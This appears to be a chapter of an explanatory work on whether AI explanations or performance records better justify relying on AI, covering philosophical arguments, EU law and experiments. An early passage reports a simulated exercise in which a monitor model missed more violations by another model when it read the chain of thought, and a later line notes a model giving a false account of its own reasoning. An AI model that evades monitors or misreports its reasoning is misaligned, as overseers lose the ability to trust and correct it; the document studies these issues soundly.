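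Explanations don't always have an effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of an AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups, and people's own ratings of how much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly. People were more confident when the AI was right and when it expressed more certainty, whichever explanation they had seen.

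Automated readers may be just as easy to persuade as human ones. Exame describes a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. In its published account, OpenAI does not say how many records the monitor checked or why it did worse with the chain of thought. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, or the two related models may share blind spots. In other experiments, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they could not have seen from the actions alone.

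## Can a record of good performance replace reasons?

A system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so an operator might do better to ignore them and ask how often the system has been right. A leader of AI research at Urbanside, the hospital whose radiologists used three black-box programs, thought a good record was enough. Several philosophers have defended versions of this view, and a few experiments have compared the effects of showing people reasons and showing them results.

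### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already accept a good record in place of reasons. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Convincing reasons have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for their lower accuracy.

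London's examples support controlled testing more than they support a long history of use. Surgeons had plenty of experience with radical mastectomy, but it took trials to expose the mistake. He therefore wants hospitals to test a system against current practice, use it only for the tasks it was tested on, and keep auditing it afterwards.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Under their "computational reliabilism", people are justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff can justifiably believe a dose is right even if nobody can follow the calculation.

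A track record is only part of the evidence for reliability. Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare a program's output with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on a questionable simplification in the model, look at how well earlier implementations worked, and ask experts to judge the program. JPL's engineers used several of these kinds of evidence when they tested Perseverance's onboard planner.

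Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can do better. If a second program explains a black-box model, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to follow and would take a third to explain. This is a real problem for heat maps, some of which turned out not to depend on what the model had learned. It is less serious for a system like MYCIN, which displayed its own rules. Researchers can also test whether an explanation method is reliable, as they would test a diagnostic program, without another program to explain it.

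Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about this. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the pair's article says reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere calls transparency necessary for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma's reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), presents reliabilism as a genuine alternative to transparency and adds that it can include other kinds of evidence, such as measures of a system's uncertainty.

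### Whether people's reasons are any better

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may favor an applicant within seconds for being well dressed, then give other reasons for approving the loan. People are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing explanations afterwards.

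Zerilli and colleagues criticize a UK House of Lords committee, which considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this requirement might delay the use of neural networks. Human judges and doctors cannot fully explain their own thinking either, so the rule could block a better system and leave decisions to people who are no easier to understand.

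The Psychologist reports on researchers who similarly argue that people delude themselves about how well they understand human decision-makers, and that demanding more transparency from more accurate algorithms could harm society. The magazine comments that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier, and that somebody has to provide clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

The comparison with people does not show that a record can replace reasons. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and want machines to give the kind of reasons that people give each other, which are short, selective and often about why one thing happened rather than another. For example, saying that Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice without describing her brain cells.

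But an explanation can meet this standard and still be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely claimed to have carried the 1, which is what a person might have said. People also rationalize, which is a reason to distrust explanations from both people and models.

Differences between people and machines could also justify different standards. Ten physicians are likely to make different mistakes, and one may catch another's, whereas ten hospitals that buy the same program may all make the same mistake. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if AI is at least as transparent as people, it doesn't follow that the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some kinds of situations justify asking more of algorithms than of people.

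### Patients unlike those in the record

A record describes the cases a system has already met. In an invented example, a program has diagnosed 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Right diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form of the disease | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Rare form | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

A specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare form might buy the program because of its 95.1% accuracy. If it performs as before on each form, it will be right for only 69% of the clinic's patients. The developer could prevent this by publishing the results for each group, so in this case a more detailed record would solve the problem without any explanation, although somebody has to think of the right groups to compare.

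A record of good performance can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to diagnose serious cancer when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. The diagnosis is correct at first, but five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The program keeps making the same diagnosis, and some patients have surgery for tumors that would never have harmed them. The mistake is hard to spot from the results, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials could reveal the overtreatment.

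A rationale could help here. If the program displayed the patient's zip code as a main reason for the diagnosis, a physician who knew about the factory could question the diagnosis. She might then ask for a trial, which few people would think to run while the results looked good. But a physician who had never heard of the factory would learn little from the zip code.

Treatment also distorted the record in a real case. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that was keeping patients with asthma alive. Caruana's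 group preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could read and correct.

London replies that the network accurately predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose. This is a fair point, but a hospital has to notice that the decision is different. If physicians can read a weight that makes asthma look protective, they have a chance to notice before any patient is harmed.

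### Which recommendation to reject

Even a current and relevant record does not show an operator which recommendations will be wrong. If she knows only that the system is right more often than she is, she should accept every recommendation. To do better than the system, she needs information that helps her tell its bad recommendations from its good ones.

A system's average performance is too little for an operator to judge a particular decision. Reasons might help, but in the experiments with pilots, clinicians and students they often did not. Other information can also help. The operator may have seen something the system did not, as Perseverance's drivers had when they corrected Claude's route near the sand ripples. She may also know how the system performs on different kinds of cases, or have a reliable confidence score. The limits of an average therefore don't by themselves show that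 she needs the system's reasons.

Véliz and colleagues ask whether transparency could at least protect against complacency, since a clinician who can retrace a recommendation can be held more accountable for accepting it. They leave the question open, and the convoy and emergency-landing experiments had mixed results.

### Disputed goals and responsibility

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby might never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, but they weigh the risks differently.

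When software recommends a treatment, the recommendation may already include a value judgment. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient for whom an algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy. She and her doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. A record of how long previous patients survived would not help her if she preferred less pain to a longer life.

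The patient may not need a full explanation of the program's recommendation. Designers could state once that the program ranks treatments by expected survival, without giving reasons for each recommendation. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the program rank several suitable treatments and that either it or the physician describe their risks. The patient can then choose according to her values, even if nobody can follow how the program made its predictions.

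Someone must also be responsible for the decision. Some critics argue that physicians cannot be responsible for a diagnosis they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma counter that physicians already take responsibility for their use of MRI scanners, which they do not fully understand. But radiologists interpret the images from an MRI scanner, while a diagnostic program may provide the interpretation itself. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the input data. The pediatric radiologists at Urbanside would have struggled to do this.

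People affected by a decision may want to challenge it, and Zerilli and colleagues note that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. If a bank refuses someone a loan, telling them that its software is right 95% of the time doesn't help them find out whether the refusal was one of its mistakes.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. Such an explanation is useful if it points to evidence that others can check, but one that is merely plausible may make a bad decision easier to defend.

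*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability on more practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate system does not help patients if clinicians ignore it. But Tapestry's experience with its allocators shows that designers cannot assume staff will prefer the interpretable model.

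How much a person needs to understand also depends on whether anyone reviews the decision. Blackman considers the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box medical algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, requires both evidence of performance and some understanding of the system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

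Developers must design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, describe known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, report how well it works for particular groups of people.

An organization that uses such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The system's design must enable these people to:

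- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever tools are available for this
- disregard or override its output, or stop the system

The Act doesn't say that operators must receive a rationale for every recommendation. A separate provision gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so its staff need enough information to do that.

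The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already restricts some fully automated decisions about individuals. Zerilli and colleagues point out that its phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in a nonbinding part of the text.

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems, and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. Organizations should check which timetable is in force for their system.

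### Showing people outcomes or explanations

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of reasons and results in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. After seeing an AI's prediction, they could revise their estimates.

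Some participants also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either overall (made with SHAP) or for that couple (made with LIME). Some learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had really gone on a second date. The researchers combined these options into six groups and measured how far people moved toward the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction).

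If someone first says 40%, the AI says 80% and she changes her answer to 60%, the weight is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the AI's answer. This weight measures reliance, although the researchers call it a measure of trust.

Seeing the outcomes increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects, and only the overall chart in the first experiment produced a statistically significant one. The next table combines both experiments and shows how much participants' errors fell after they saw the AI's predictions:

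| | No chart | Overall factors | Factors for this couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes not shown | 14.6% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| Outcomes shown | 18.5% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Outcomes improved accuracy significantly in the first experiment but not in the second. The charts did not significantly improve it in either.

People who saw no chart improved 57% of their estimates whether or not they saw outcomes. With outcomes, the average improvement grew from 30.7% to 43.3%, but the average worsening also grew, from 62.3% to 71.7%. This suggests that people who saw outcomes moved further toward the AI's predictions without becoming much better at choosing when to do so. They gained overall because the AI was usually more accurate than they were.

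Seeing outcomes could also reduce trust in the AI. Participants who learned that following it had made an estimate worse tended to follow it less for the next couple. Ahn and colleagues found that this loss of trust was associated with larger errors. A single failure is weak evidence against a system that predicts probabilities, since even a good 80% prediction should fail one time in five.

### A record shown as running profits

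Ahn's participants saw one outcome at a time and had to piece together the AI's record themselves. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues displayed a running total. Their participants managed an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, they made their own estimate and then chose whether to adopt the software's recommendation instead.

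One group received no explanation of how the software worked. Three other groups received an explanation of its purpose, its step-by-step calculation, or both. A fifth group saw the software's total profits next to their own.

| | Recommendations followed | Trust afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Purpose | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| Calculation | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Purpose and calculation | 35.7% | 4.33 |
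| Running profits | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Participants who saw the running profits reported the most trust, but they did not follow significantly more recommendations than the group with no explanation. People who received both explanations followed the fewest, even though they reported slightly more trust than those who received none. Altintas and colleagues suspect that seeing the calculation led people to think they could do better themselves. This resembles the "overconfident troubleshooting" at Tapestry.

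They were usually wrong to think so. Only 52 of the 609 people in the analysis earned more than the software would have. On average, participants could have earned about 10% more by always following it, and 27% more when demand varied widely. People followed the software more often when demand varied widely than when it was steady (48.3% against 37.5%), but they trusted it less (3.82 against 4.82).

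The evidence for running profits is limited because the researchers recruited that group in September 2022, four months after the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Neither this experiment nor Ahn's used software that performed worse than the participants, so they cannot show whether a record would help people abandon a bad system, which is just as important as learning to use a good one.

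### What the pooled studies show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

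People with AI still did better than people without it (g = 0.64). The loss occurred mainly where the AI was better than people, because people overruled some of its right answers. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were also more promising for creating content than the overall average suggests.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between AI systems that gave explanations and those that didn't. If a system is clearly more accurate than its operators, an organization may therefore lose more from their mistaken corrections than it gains from their good ones, with or without reasons. The organization would need only a good record of performance to learn this.

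That conclusion holds only for tasks like those in the experiments, where the researchers knew the right answers and could count mistakes. An average over many short tasks also provides little information about rare, fatal errors. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than those available in 2026, and results from newer systems could strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Explanations may raise trust somewhat, but the correlation does not show whether that trust is deserved or leads to better decisions.

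### When nobody learns the outcome

Sometimes no record of performance exists. An employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A surgeon who removes a tumor cannot learn whether it would have stayed harmless. Other questions, such as whether a student should buy a laptop or a tablet, may have no single right answer.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to judge a language model's recommendation in such cases. They vary the question and observe whether the model still chooses the same option. The results form a "reliance certificate", which has four levels:

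| Test | Example | If the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Is a laptop or a tablet better for college students? | No support for the recommendation |
| Change the wording but not the decision | Name the tablet first, or ask which is worse | No support for the recommendation |
| Narrow the question | Engineering students | Support depends on the details |
| Broaden or shift the question | High-school students | Support covers the original question but not every related one |

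A recommendation that passes every test receives the highest level, "strong warrant". The certificate doesn't describe how the model reached its choice, so an operator can use the certificate without knowing whether the model's stated reasons are faithful. If the choice changes for engineering students, the operator knows to ask what the student will study.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in the first two kinds of test on 25 questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so on 81. A model's reported confidence was a poor substitute for these tests. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

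The questions had no known right answers, so the researchers judged the certificates indirectly. They put each question to about 20 people and measured how much their answers agreed. For six of the seven models, certificates tended to be higher on questions where people agreed more, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. In a separate test, experts assigned 40 questions to the four levels in advance, and the best model's certificates matched the experts' levels for 60% of them.

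Neither agreement nor consistency proves that an answer is correct. People were almost evenly split on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, but two Claude models gave the same answer throughout and received the highest certificate. The tests cannot show whether the models were consistently right or consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model could earn the highest certificate for every recommendation, and that an automated set of questions may miss the one detail that matters.

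They also have not tested whether operators make better decisions with a certificate. They suggest testing this on decisions whose quality researchers can eventually judge by an independent standard. An organization would then have a record of how well the certificates work, but only from cases where someone learned the outcome.
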